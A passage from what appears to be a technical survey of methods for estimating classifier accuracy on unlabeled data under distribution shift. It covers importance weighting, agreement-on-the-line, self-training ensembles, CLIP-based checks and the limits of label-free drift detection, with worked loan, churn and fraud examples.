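PAPE has the smallest error in every column, but its average lead over importance weighting in estimating accuracy is only about 0.06 percentage points for a model with 80% accuracy. This difference is statistically significant because there are so many batches. There is also little room for improvement, since even an estimator that knew each batch's expected accuracy would have an error of about 0.8 units from sampling noise. PAPE's advantage is larger when performance changes a lot. Root-mean-square error, which penalizes large misses more heavily, was 1.34 units for F1 with PAPE, 1.74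 with importance weighting and 2.12 with unweighted calibrated confidence.

Białek and colleagues also varied the batch size from 100 to 5,000 for one model and data set. Every method did worse on small batches, and importance weighting worsened the most. They then tested the methods on eight data sets from TableShift, a collection of tabular tasks with larger shifts that may not be pure covariate shift. PAPE again had the smallest errors, at 1.52 units for accuracy, compared with 1.59 for importance weighting and 2.11 for the unchanged reference figure. However, they fitted the estimators on labeled data that included cases from the shifted populations, which would not normally be available for a newly deployed model.

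### Slices chosen by the user

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) points out that importance weighting performs poorly when the old and new inputs barely overlap. Its method, also called Mandoline, computes weights by estimating density ratios from slices instead of raw features. Slices are groups that users expect to matter, such as "newcomer" or "applied by phone", and users write short functions that assign each case to them. An applicant without a close match in the reference data can still share a slice with applicants who are in it.

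The weights can correct only for changes that the slices capture. Suppose the bank uses just two slices, existing customers and newcomers. The model is wrong about 47% of newcomers who are students and 17% of other newcomers. If students make up 10% of newcomers in the reference data, the newcomers' error rate is 20%. If the campaign also raises the share of students among newcomers to 50%, the newcomers' error rate rises to 32% and the overall rate to 15.8%, but weighting by slice still gives 11%. The method therefore depends on the error rate within each combination of slices staying the same.

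Users choose slices by rules of thumb, so the slices can be noisy, correlated or incomplete. Ordinary density-ratio estimation doesn't account for these flaws, while *Mandoline* reports little loss of performance with noisy slices. Białek and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because users must say in advance what kind of shift to expect.

### When labels and a few features shift together

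A campaign could bring in more phone applications and also attract people who are more likely to default than earlier phone applicants with the same details. Neither covariate shift nor label shift describes this. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes a broader assumption called sparse joint shift. The labels and a small number of features may change together, but the other features keep the same distribution for each combination of label and shifted features:

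P(other features | label, shifted features) stays the same.

This kind of shift is label shift when no features shift. It also includes covariate shift if only a few features change and the others keep the same distribution given those few. The weights depend on both the label and the shifted features, so the bank can't get them from a domain classifier, which sees only the inputs. The bank has to infer the new label shares from the features that haven't shifted.

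Suppose the application channel is the only shifted feature. Among phone applicants, the model predicts default for 60% of defaulters and 5% of repayers. With a default rate of 10%, it predicts default for 0.6 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 10.5% of phone applicants. After the campaign, that share rises to 21.5%. If defaulters and repayers who apply by phone otherwise look as they did before, the new default rate d satisfies 0.6d + 0.05(1 − d) = 21.5%, so d is 30%. The model's error rate for phone applicants is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 15.5%, up from 8.5%.

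Under covariate shift, the same applications would imply a default rate of about 16% and an error rate of about 13%. The sparse joint shift estimate is more accurate only if its assumption holds.

The paper's estimation framework, SEES, is meant to estimate the size of a change in performance and explain it. The paper also shows that the shift is identifiable under further assumptions, meaning that unlabeled data are enough to determine it. In the example, they are not enough if the model flags defaulters and repayers equally often, because the share it flags then doesn't depend on the default rate. The paper's conclusion suggests collecting a small number of new labels as the next way to improve the estimates.

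### Population change and faulty data

Inputs can also change because the software that records them breaks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers listen less, more of them are likely to leave. But recorded activity may also fall because the software fails to match some subscribers to their listening data and enters zeros instead. In that case, their real activity and their risk of leaving haven't changed.

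Suppose 10% of subscribers are inactive, and 60% of these leave, compared with 5% of active ones. A model that predicts that only inactive subscribers will leave has an error rate of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. The fault then records zero activity for a random half of the subscribers, so 55% now appear inactive. Importance weighting treats them all as truly inactive and estimates an error rate of 0.55 × 40% + 0.45 × 5% ≈ 24%. But only 15% of those who appear inactive will leave, so the true error rate is 0.55 × 85% + 0.45 × 5% = 49%. The fault has changed the relation between the recorded inputs and the labels, although the subscribers themselves have not changed.

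Leest and colleagues simulated both kinds of change with real subscriber data. The next table gives the average error in estimating F1, in percentage points.

| Change | Reference F1, unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More subscribers with low activity | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Activity recorded as zero for half of them | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

This version of optimal transport pairs each new case with a reference case and uses the reference case's label, which is suitable when a recording fault has changed the data but not when the population has changed. When both changes occurred, the two methods did worse than the unadjusted reference score.

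Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the fault on the reference data. For example, if records from the data-processing software show that half of the lookups failed, the analyst sets activity to zero for half of the reference cases and runs the model on the altered inputs. The analyst then compares the predictions with the known labels, weighting the cases for population change. The weights use only data that the fault did not affect, such as age and country. In the example, this gives the correct error rate of 49%.

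The main experiments used the twelve public TableShift data sets, the subscriber data, taxi trips and loans, all with simulated faults. These are the average errors in estimating accuracy, in percentage points, when some of the data were missing:

| Method | TableShift | Subscribers | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy, unchanged | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Importance weighting on all features | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
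| Reproducing the fault only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Weighting on unaffected features only | 2.54 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Reproducing the fault and weighting | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

The combination was usually, but not always, the most accurate. For F1 on the loans with missing data, its error was 3.39 points, compared with 2.90 for the unchanged reference score. The combination also needs detailed records of what went wrong, and the main experiments assumed that the analyst had identified every fault. In a separate test with four faults at once, the estimates became less accurate as fewer of them were identified. Weighting on unaffected features can also miss changes in the affected ones. If the activity data are out of date, weights based on age and country cannot capture a fall in listening among people of the same age and country.

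Leest and colleagues also followed a subscriber model over twelve weeks with five simulated faults. Labels arrived after 37 days. To estimate the gain from repairing a fault, they compared a test that reproduced every identified fault with one that left out only that fault. In week 6, a lookup of user profiles failed for many subscribers, but repairing it would have improved the model little. Correcting a faulty payment category would have improved it most. On average, the combined method estimated performance better than importance weighting, but it missed a sharp fall in week 8. Performance fell that week even without the simulated faults, and the share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause.

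## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Confidence scores and importance weights rely on one model's outputs or on old labels. Comparing its predictions with a second model's provides another kind of evidence. If two classifiers predict different outcomes for the same loan applicant, at least one is wrong, and counting these disagreements requires no labels.

The number of disagreements is consistent with a wide range of error rates, though. Suppose two models are each wrong on about 10% of inputs. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, and if their mistakes fall on different inputs, they disagree on about 20%. In general, two models that each have an error rate of ε can disagree on any fraction of inputs from 0 to 2ε.

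Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate between two neural networks is often close to their error rate, ε. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and compared their predictions on test images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. When the two networks learned from separate halves of the training data, the error rate was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate. When they learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting weights or the order of the images, it was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Training on the same data is more practical because each network can use the whole training set, but the disagreement rate then usually underestimates the error.

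### Why disagreement can equal the error rate

Imagine training many copies of a model that differ only by chance. Let q(k, x) be the share of copies that predict class k for input x. Then

probability that two random copies disagree on x = 1 − Σ q(k, x) × q(k, x),

probability that a random copy is wrong on x = 1 − Σ q(k, x) × P(Y = k | x),

where both sums run over the classes. The two are equal if the true label varies in the same way as the prediction of one more copy.

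For example, suppose 80% of the copies predict repayment for one kind of application and 20% predict default. Two copies disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If 80% of these applicants do repay, a copy is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. If a recession lowers the share who repay to 60%, the error rate rises to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%. The disagreement stays at 32% because the copies receive the same applications as before.

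The equality therefore requires the ensemble, meaning the whole collection of copies, to be calibrated. When a share q of the copies votes for a class, that class must be correct a fraction q of the time. Calibration for the most popular class alone is not enough. If 60% of the copies vote for class A and 40% for B, while the true labels are 60% A and 40% C, the ensemble is calibrated for A, but two copies disagree 48% of the time and a copy is wrong 64% of the time. Jiang and colleagues prove that calibration on average over all the classes is enough, and that the gap between disagreement and error is at most the remaining calibration error.

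Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this reasoning is circular. The copies must be calibrated on the new data, and checking that requires the labels the method was supposed to replace. They also show that the disagreement rate is the error rate the ensemble predicts for itself, so the method is related to average confidence. In their experiments, ensembles became less calibrated as their members disagreed more, even on data without shift. The estimate is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when it is most needed for monitoring. Jiang and colleagues noted the circularity in the final version of their paper.

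Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement can still estimate error accurately after a shift. They used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, training networks on one style and testing them on all four. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched the error rate except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. They call these observations preliminary. A user could not have identified the three exceptions from the disagreement rate alone.

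The main risk of estimating accuracy from agreement is that the models make the same mistakes. If every boat in the training photographs is on water, both models may learn to label anything on water a boat. They would then label every picture of a seaplane on water a boat, and the estimated error rate would be zero even though every prediction was wrong.

### Fitting a line to agreement

Agreement, the share of inputs on which two models predict the same class, can be useful even when it doesn't equal accuracy. Miller and colleagues (2021) compared many models on old and new data and found that their accuracies often lie close to a straight line. When this pattern, called accuracy-on-the-line, holds, a model's accuracy on the old data predicts its accuracy on the new. Fitting the line requires labels for the new data, but Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line*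 that agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows nearly the same line, which an analyst can fit without them.

The points lie closer to a straight line after a probit transform, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The simpler of the paper's two methods, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Take several networks and measure the agreement of each pair on the reference data and on the deployment data.
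2. Transform all the agreement rates with Φ⁻¹.
3. Fit a line, Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b.
4. Put a model's reference accuracy into the same formula in place of the old agreement. The result, transformed back, is the estimated accuracy on the deployment data.

For the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has slope a = 0.857 and intercept b = −0.205. A model with a reference accuracy of 95% has a transformed accuracy of 1.645, so the line gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.6%. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies has a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, and gives 87.9%. The estimate is therefore 0.7 points too high for a model exactly on that line.

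ALine-S uses a model's agreement with other models only to fit the line. The second method, ALine-D, also takes account of whether a particular pair agrees more or less than the line predicts. For each pair it calculates

average transformed new accuracy = Φ⁻¹(new agreement) + a × (average transformed old accuracy − Φ⁻¹(old agreement)).

Suppose two models have reference accuracies of 95% and 93% and agree on 92% of the reference data. The line predicts that they will agree on 84% of CIFAR-10.1, and ALine-S estimates their average accuracy there at about 87.1%. If they actually agree on only 82%, the formula gives 85.3% instead. Both averages are computed on the transformed scale. One pair gives only the average for two models, but three models form three pairs, which is enough to find each model's accuracy. If the transformed averages are m₁₂, m₁₃ and m₂₃, the first model's transformed accuracy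 is m₁₂ + m₁₃ − m₂₃. With more models there are more equations than unknowns, and ALine-D finds the accuracies that fit them best.

### Results on image benchmarks

Baek and colleagues examined more than 20 benchmarks and hundreds of separately trained networks. They had at least 150 networks for most of the eight shifts in the next table, and about 50 for ImageNetV2. R² measures how closely the points follow the line, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect fit).

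| Shift | Accuracy line: slope, intercept | R² | Agreement line: slope, intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762, −0.289 | 0.974 | 0.766, −0.266 | 0.974 |
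| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |

The next table gives average estimation errors in percentage points. "Plain agreement" uses the agreement rate as the accuracy estimate, and ATC is the confidence threshold method described earlier. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different experiments.

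| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

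Plain agreement does badly here partly because the networks have different architectures, so the argument about random copies doesn't apply. The line corrects for this by using the reference labels to measure how far agreement and accuracy differ on the old data. ATC is about as good as ALine-D on several shifts, but it tends to fail for models that do poorly on the new data, whereas ALine-D works about equally well for good and bad models.

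An owner with only one model can measure agreement between its checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Baek and colleagues saved a network every five passes through the CIFAR-10 training data and estimated each checkpoint's accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 with an average error of 2.19 points. With checkpoints of an ImageNet model, the error on ImageNetV2 was 3.61 points. Both errors are larger than those from separately trained networks, but the checkpoints require no extra training.

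The method works for fewer kinds of model than accuracy-on-the-line, which also holds for many older kinds. Baek and colleagues tried logistic regression, random forests, nearest neighbors and other classifiers. Agreement between these models often followed a line too, but generally not the one their accuracies followed. A bank that scores applicants with a random forest therefore can't assume the two lines match.

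### How much a poor fit reveals

The R² of the agreement line can be computed without labels, which gives this method a check that confidence methods lack. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, R² was 0.226 and 0.424, showing that agreement didn't follow a line closely. Accuracy didn't either, and the estimates were off by about five percentage points. Baek and colleagues call a fit strong when R² is at least 0.95 and weak when it is at most 0.75. They chose these limits to describe the eight shifts in the first table. In their wider set of benchmarks, the match between the agreement and accuracy lines improved gradually as R² rose.

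A good fit is weaker evidence. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line has an R² of 0.996 but still differs from the accuracy line. At a reference accuracy of 95%, the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. This four-point gap is about as large as the method's average error on that data set. Baek and colleagues report that the method's error is at most two points where agreement is on the line, but their own results exceed that limit on CIFAR-10.2 and, slightly, on ImageNetV2.

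The check also can't detect a change that doesn't affect the inputs, such as the recession in the bank example. Every pair of models then agrees as often as it did on the reference data, so the line has a slope of 1, an intercept of 0 and an almost perfect fit. The estimated accuracy stays at its reference value even though the true accuracy has fallen.

### Making fine-tuned models differ

Many developers now fine-tune a foundation model instead of training a network from scratch. They take a model that another organization has trained on a very large and varied dataset, and briefly train it further for their own task. Several fine-tuned copies of one foundation model may be so similar that they make the same mistakes on new data. Agreement then stays high while accuracy falls, so the method overestimates accuracy.

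*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways to make such copies differ. The first gives each copy different random starting weights in its head, the final layer that turns the model's internal representation into a prediction. The second shuffles the order of the training data, and the third trains each copy on a different random 10% of the data. The copies also train for different lengths of time, because fitting a line requires models with a range of accuracies.

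Only the random heads reliably produced an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With the other two, the agreement line lay too close to the diagonal, where agreement is the same on old and new data. The next table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true value, so an estimate of 55% for a true accuracy of 50% counts as an error of 10%. In the SQuAD tasks, a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, and it is scored by F1 instead of accuracy. In SNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

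| What differs between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | SQuAD, Amazon reviews | SQuAD, Reddit posts | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the head | 14.64 | 6.34 | 3.48 | 11.70 |
| Order of the training data | 37.01 | 10.30 | 9.59 | 15.40 |
| Subset of the training data | 35.85 | 16.21 | 13.94 | 15.50 |

The source of randomness matters much less for networks trained from scratch, because long training makes the copies differ whichever source is used. The 2024 paper has no theory of why random heads work better, so anyone with a new kind of model has to test whether they do on a shift with labels.

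An analyst can also combine different foundation models. The paper reports that the scores and agreement of language models fine-tuned from several families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, followed the same line on question answering and text classification. Image models may behave differently, since earlier work found that models trained on different image collections can follow different accuracy lines.

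With random heads, and several base models for the text tasks, ALine-D's error was 3.61% on both the Amazon and Reddit questions, compared with 24.35% and 19.06% for ATC. Results on images were mixed. The error on ImageNetV2 was 8.44%, compared with 3.02% for ATC, and on one shift to artworks it was 17.78%. These averages exclude shifts where the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less, so passing that check doesn't guarantee a small error. The method also failed for foundation models used without fine-tuning. The paper advises against using agreement as the only signal of performance on new data.

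### Training an ensemble to find mistakes

Instead of fitting a line, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, try to make the other models disagree with the deployed one wherever it is wrong. Their method also indicates which predictions are probably mistakes:

1. Train several check models, usually five, on the original training data.
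2. Let them vote on every unlabeled deployment input. If the majority disagrees with the deployed model, mark the input as a suspected mistake and give it the majority's class as a provisional label.
3. Train the check models again on the original data plus the suspected mistakes, which count for much less.
4. Repeat the vote and the training, five times in the main experiments. The estimated accuracy is the share of inputs not marked at the end.

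Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 inputs. In the first vote, the check models mark 120 of these mistakes and 20 correct predictions as errors, which gives an estimated accuracy of 86%. If they mark 180 of the mistakes and the same 20 correct predictions in the last vote, the estimate is 80%, which is the true accuracy.

Repetition can help in two ways. Some provisional labels are right, so the check models learn to classify similar inputs correctly. The new training also makes the check models more alike on the inputs already marked, and Chen and colleagues observed that they then vary more on the others. The estimate is accurate only if the check models are rarely wrong where the deployed model is right and keep disagreeing with it on the inputs already marked. On the deployed model's remaining mistakes, they must either be right or differ among themselves, because the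 method never marks a mistake that they all repeat.

Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of check model on 59 pairs of training and test data. One kind starts from different random weights. The other uses representation matching, which trains a network so that its internal representations of old and new inputs have similar distributions. The table gives average estimation errors in percentage points for an ordinary deployed network. Proxy risk is an earlier method that searches for the single check model that disagrees most with the deployed one.

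| Data | Average confidence | Proxy risk | Random weights | Representation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from different sources | 40.4 | 8.5 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office objects | 5.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 35.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 38.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 29.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Representation matching works best on every dataset except iWildCam, where the mix of animals differs between the old and new images. With different mixes, matching the two distributions can place one species' new images where another species' old ones were. The user therefore has to know something about the shift to choose the right version. On the digits, the wrong choice raises the error from 2.3 points to 16.4. The ensemble also has to be retrained for every batch of deployment data, which takes a lot of computation for a monitor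 that runs every day.

### When better models do worse on new data

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a line can also slope downward, so that models with higher accuracy on old data have lower accuracy on new data. This happened when the training data contained wrong labels, the models memorized those labels, and the inputs had many "nuisance features", which are irrelevant to the true class.

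To memorize a wrong label, a model has to use features that distinguish that example from correctly labeled ones, so it gives weight to nuisance features. These weights may do little harm until the nuisance features shift. Suppose a linear classifier gives an input a score of 3, where a positive score means the correct class, and puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 nuisance features. In deployment, each of these features moves independently by 0.5 on average in the direction that lowers the score, with a standard deviation of 1. The score falls by 5 on average, and the classifier gets the input wrong about 98% of the time. With 50 such features, the score falls by only 2.5 on average, and the classifier gets the input wrong about 24% of the time. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the risk of a mistake, and this bound rises with the number of nuisance features the model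 uses.

In their simulations, more training data raised accuracy on the old distribution, but it also added more wrong labels for the model to memorize, and accuracy on the shifted data fell.

The same reversal occurred with real images. In one experiment, models classified handwritten digits as below five or not. The digit's color usually matched the label in training but was a weaker clue in the test data. With few wrong labels, accuracy on the old and new data rose together, but with many, one rose as the other fell. In the other experiment, the researchers trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the class, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. The reversal appeared in networks that memorized all the noisy labels, but not in those that stopped short of this or were trained without the noise.

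Whether a reversal in accuracy misleads agreement-on-the-line depends on whether agreement reverses too. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time on old data and 70% on new data, while another is right 90% and 60% of the time. If agreement on the new data also fell as agreement on the old data rose, the fitted line could still give the right estimates. If the agreement line sloped upward, it would rank the second model higher on the new data, where it is worse. Sanyal and colleagues report the reversal for accuracy, which doesn't establish whether agreement reverses, and Baek and colleagues left such negative correlations for later study. Noise with a probability of 0.5 is also extreme. A practical precaution is to check whether the models have memorized training labels known to be unreliable, since the reversal appeared only when they had.

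### A second opinion from outside

Copies trained on the same data may share its gaps, so another option is to consult a model with a different background. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use CLIP or SigLIP, two public foundation models that learned from images paired with text. Such a model can classify an image without further training by measuring how well it matches the name of each class. The method, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), works as follows:

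1. Run both models on the unlabeled images. The outside model's raw scores are almost the same for every class, so choose a temperature that brings its probabilities as close as possible to those of the deployed model.
2. For each image, average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Multiply the deployed model's probability for each class by the averaged one and add up the products. A high total means that the deployed model is confident and the average supports it.
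4. Set a threshold for these totals on the reference data and use it to estimate the new error rate, as in ATC.

Suppose that for one image, the deployed model gives probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the outside model gives 0.3 and 0.7. The weights are 0.9/1.6 = 0.56 and 0.7/1.6 = 0.44, so the weighted average is 0.64 for "cat" and 0.36 for "dog", and the total is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.61. If the outside model had given 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the total would be 0.75. With a threshold of 0.65, FRAP counts the prediction as a mistake in the first case and as correct in the second.

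The tests covered 18 combinations of data and shift, with different architectures, random seeds and stages of training. These are the average estimation errors in percentage points:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 |
| Confidence optimal transport with threshold | 6.72 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.32 |
| ATC | 8.45 |
| Average confidence | 12.30 |
| Disagreement between two copies | 14.87 |

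FRAP with CLIP has the lowest average error, but it beats optimal transport by only 0.19 points and came first in just six of the 18 tests. On natural shifts of CIFAR-10, its error was 2.14 points, compared with 7.04 for the next best method. On handwritten digits, its error was 12.42 points, compared with only 1.96 for difference of confidences. The comparison doesn't include agreement-on-the-line.

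Most of FRAP's accuracy on these tests seems to come from the deployed model's own outputs and the threshold. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP, the outside model, with random probabilities, FRAP's error rose by only about 1.6 points, to 8.10, still slightly below ATC's. CLIP alone did worse, with an average error of 10.32 points when its predictions were treated as the true labels. With SigLIP, using a fixed temperature cut the error from 7.32 to 5.65 points, the lowest in the paper. Without labels, however, nobody could have known in advance that a fixed temperature would do better.

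The outside model's different training makes shared mistakes less likely but can't rule them out. Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 20 of 100 images. If the outside model makes the same 20 mistakes and ten others, the two disagree only on those ten, all of which the deployed model gets right. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that FRAP is limited by how well the foundation model performs on new data, and they leave open how to choose one. Some tasks may have no suitable outside model. CLIP, for example, can recognize a dog but can't predict whether a loan applicant will repay.

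## A changed relation between inputs and labels

A payment company uses a model to approve or block card transactions, and the model is right 95% of the time. Small online purchases make up a fifth of the traffic. The model approves all of them, and 95% are genuine. Fraudsters then start imitating these purchases, until only half are genuine. The purchases look the same as before and still make up a fifth of the traffic. Accuracy on them falls from 95% to 50%, so overall accuracy drops by 0.2 × 45 = 9 points, to 86%.

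*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attacks in which fraud patterns change while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. A company attacked this way will eventually find out from its customers' complaints, but disputes and investigations take 30 to 180 days to produce a fraud label, according to Solozobov (2026) in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*.

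### Why label-free tests miss it

A label-free monitor can use the old labeled reference data, the new inputs X₁, …, Xₙ and the model. It may also draw random numbers U, for example to shuffle cases in a permutation test. Whatever it computes from these, whether a stability index, an average confidence or an agreement rate, is a statistic

T = g(reference data, X₁, …, Xₙ, U).

The reference data date from before the change, and the new inputs have the same distribution as they would without it. T therefore has the same distribution too. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever T exceeds a limit c, then

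power = P(T > c with the shift) = P(T > c without the shift) = false-alarm rate.

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate thus has a 5% chance of an alarm at each check, whether or not the fraudsters have changed tactics. Checking more transactions doesn't help, because the equation holds for every n. Combining several monitors doesn't help either, because the combination is also a function g.

Accuracy estimates have the same problem. Any estimate's distances from 95% and 86% add up to at least nine points, so the estimator's average error must be at least 4.5 points either before or after the change.

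Experiments can only illustrate this result. Solozobov used 1.37 million Lending Club loans and changed the relation between inputs and labels but left the inputs unchanged. Four label-free monitors necessarily measured exactly zero change in every time window. In a simulation reported in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), monitors of 22 input features never raised an alarm while a classifier deteriorated. A detector that received labels immediately raised an alarm soon after the deterioration began. When labels arrived months to years late, which the paper describes as realistic for mental-health outcomes, the detector raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

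### Which assumptions determine accuracy

Garg and colleagues study when accuracy is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine it. They assume that the analyst knows the full distribution of the labeled reference data and of the new inputs. In Proposition 1, they state that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is then identifiable if and only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one P(Y | X) in deployment.

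One direction of the proof is short. If only one set of label probabilities is possible, the analyst can put it into the formula for accuracy from the first section. For the other direction, suppose that two sets of probabilities both fit everything the analyst knows:

| Kind of transaction | Share of traffic | Fraud rate, first possibility | Fraud rate, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 30% |
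| B | 50% | 40% | 20% |

Suppose a classifier predicts "fraud" where the fraud rate is lower under the first possibility and "genuine" where it is higher, so it blocks A and approves B. Its error rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% under the first possibility and 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45% under the second. For any two sets of probabilities that differ on inputs that actually occur, a classifier built this way has two different error rates, so the data can't determine its accuracy.

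It is a very poor fraud model, but the proposition covers all classifiers. The accuracy of a particular model may be identifiable even when the label probabilities are not. For example, a model that approves everything has an error rate of 25% under both possibilities.

Assuming covariate shift, label shift or sparse joint shift can, under suitable conditions, leave only one possible value for the model's accuracy. Garg and colleagues conclude that every estimation method depends on some assumption about the shift, including their own method, average thresholded confidence.

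### One set of inputs, two error rates

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves with different means. Suppose the means are −1 and 1, both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common in the reference data. In deployment, 80% of the inputs come from the class with mean −1. The model predicts the class with mean 1 whenever the input x is above 0.5.

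If label shift caused the change, the first class now makes up 80% of cases and the error rate within each class is the same as before. The model misclassifies 6.7% of the first class and 30.9% of the second, so the overall error rate is 0.8 × 6.7% + 0.2 × 30.9% = 11.5%.

If covariate shift caused the change, the label probabilities for each input are the same as before, so the probability of the second class is still 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). Averaging the model's chance of a mistake over the new inputs then gives an error rate of 18.2%. At x = 0, for example, the model predicts the first class, which is wrong half the time under covariate shift but only 20% of the time under label shift.

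The gap depends on where the model draws its boundary:

| Predicts the second class above | Error on reference data | Error under covariate shift | Error under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 18.8% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 18.8% | 18.2% | 11.5% |

The two errors are equal when the boundary is at 0. Both classes then have an error rate of 15.9%, so changing their shares doesn't change the overall error. Under covariate shift, the chance of a mistake depends only on the distance from zero, which has the same distribution under both curves. The paper's appendix wrongly rules out this case because of a sign error. The impossibility result still holds, because one model with two possible error rates is enough to prove it. With the boundary at 0.5, any method that gives the right answer under covariate shift is 6.7 points off under label shift.

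### When the inputs change as well

A change in the relation between inputs and labels often comes with a change in the inputs. For example, fraudsters who imitate small purchases may do so at unusual hours or from new devices. The usual terms are "real drift" for a change in P(Y | X) and "virtual drift" for a change in P(X) (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*). *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a detector without labels can find mixtures of the two.

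A change in the relation between inputs and labels may alter the inputs only slightly. Suppose that 0.5% of transactions are fraudulent and that fraudsters replace all of them with a different kind. The share of transactions below any given amount can then move by at most half a percentage point. In a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the amounts, a difference of half a point reaches significance at the 5% level only with about 150,000 transactions in each sample.

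Some detectors look for changes that could affect the model's performance. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes counting the inputs that fall in the classifier's region of uncertainty. On ten data sets, this produced far fewer false alarms than monitoring the features. It can help when new fraud tactics produce transactions that the model is uncertain about, but not when the model approves them with confidence.

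*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model, the student, to imitate the predictions of the deployed model, the teacher, on the training inputs. After deployment, both models classify every input, and a Page-Hinkley test, a variant of the cumulative sum, raises an alarm if they start to disagree more often.

Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher on 2% of familiar inputs and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If the share of unfamiliar inputs rises from 5% to 40%, disagreement rises from 2.4% to 5.2%. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that without labels they can use only the input distribution, P(X), so their method relies on such changes in the inputs.

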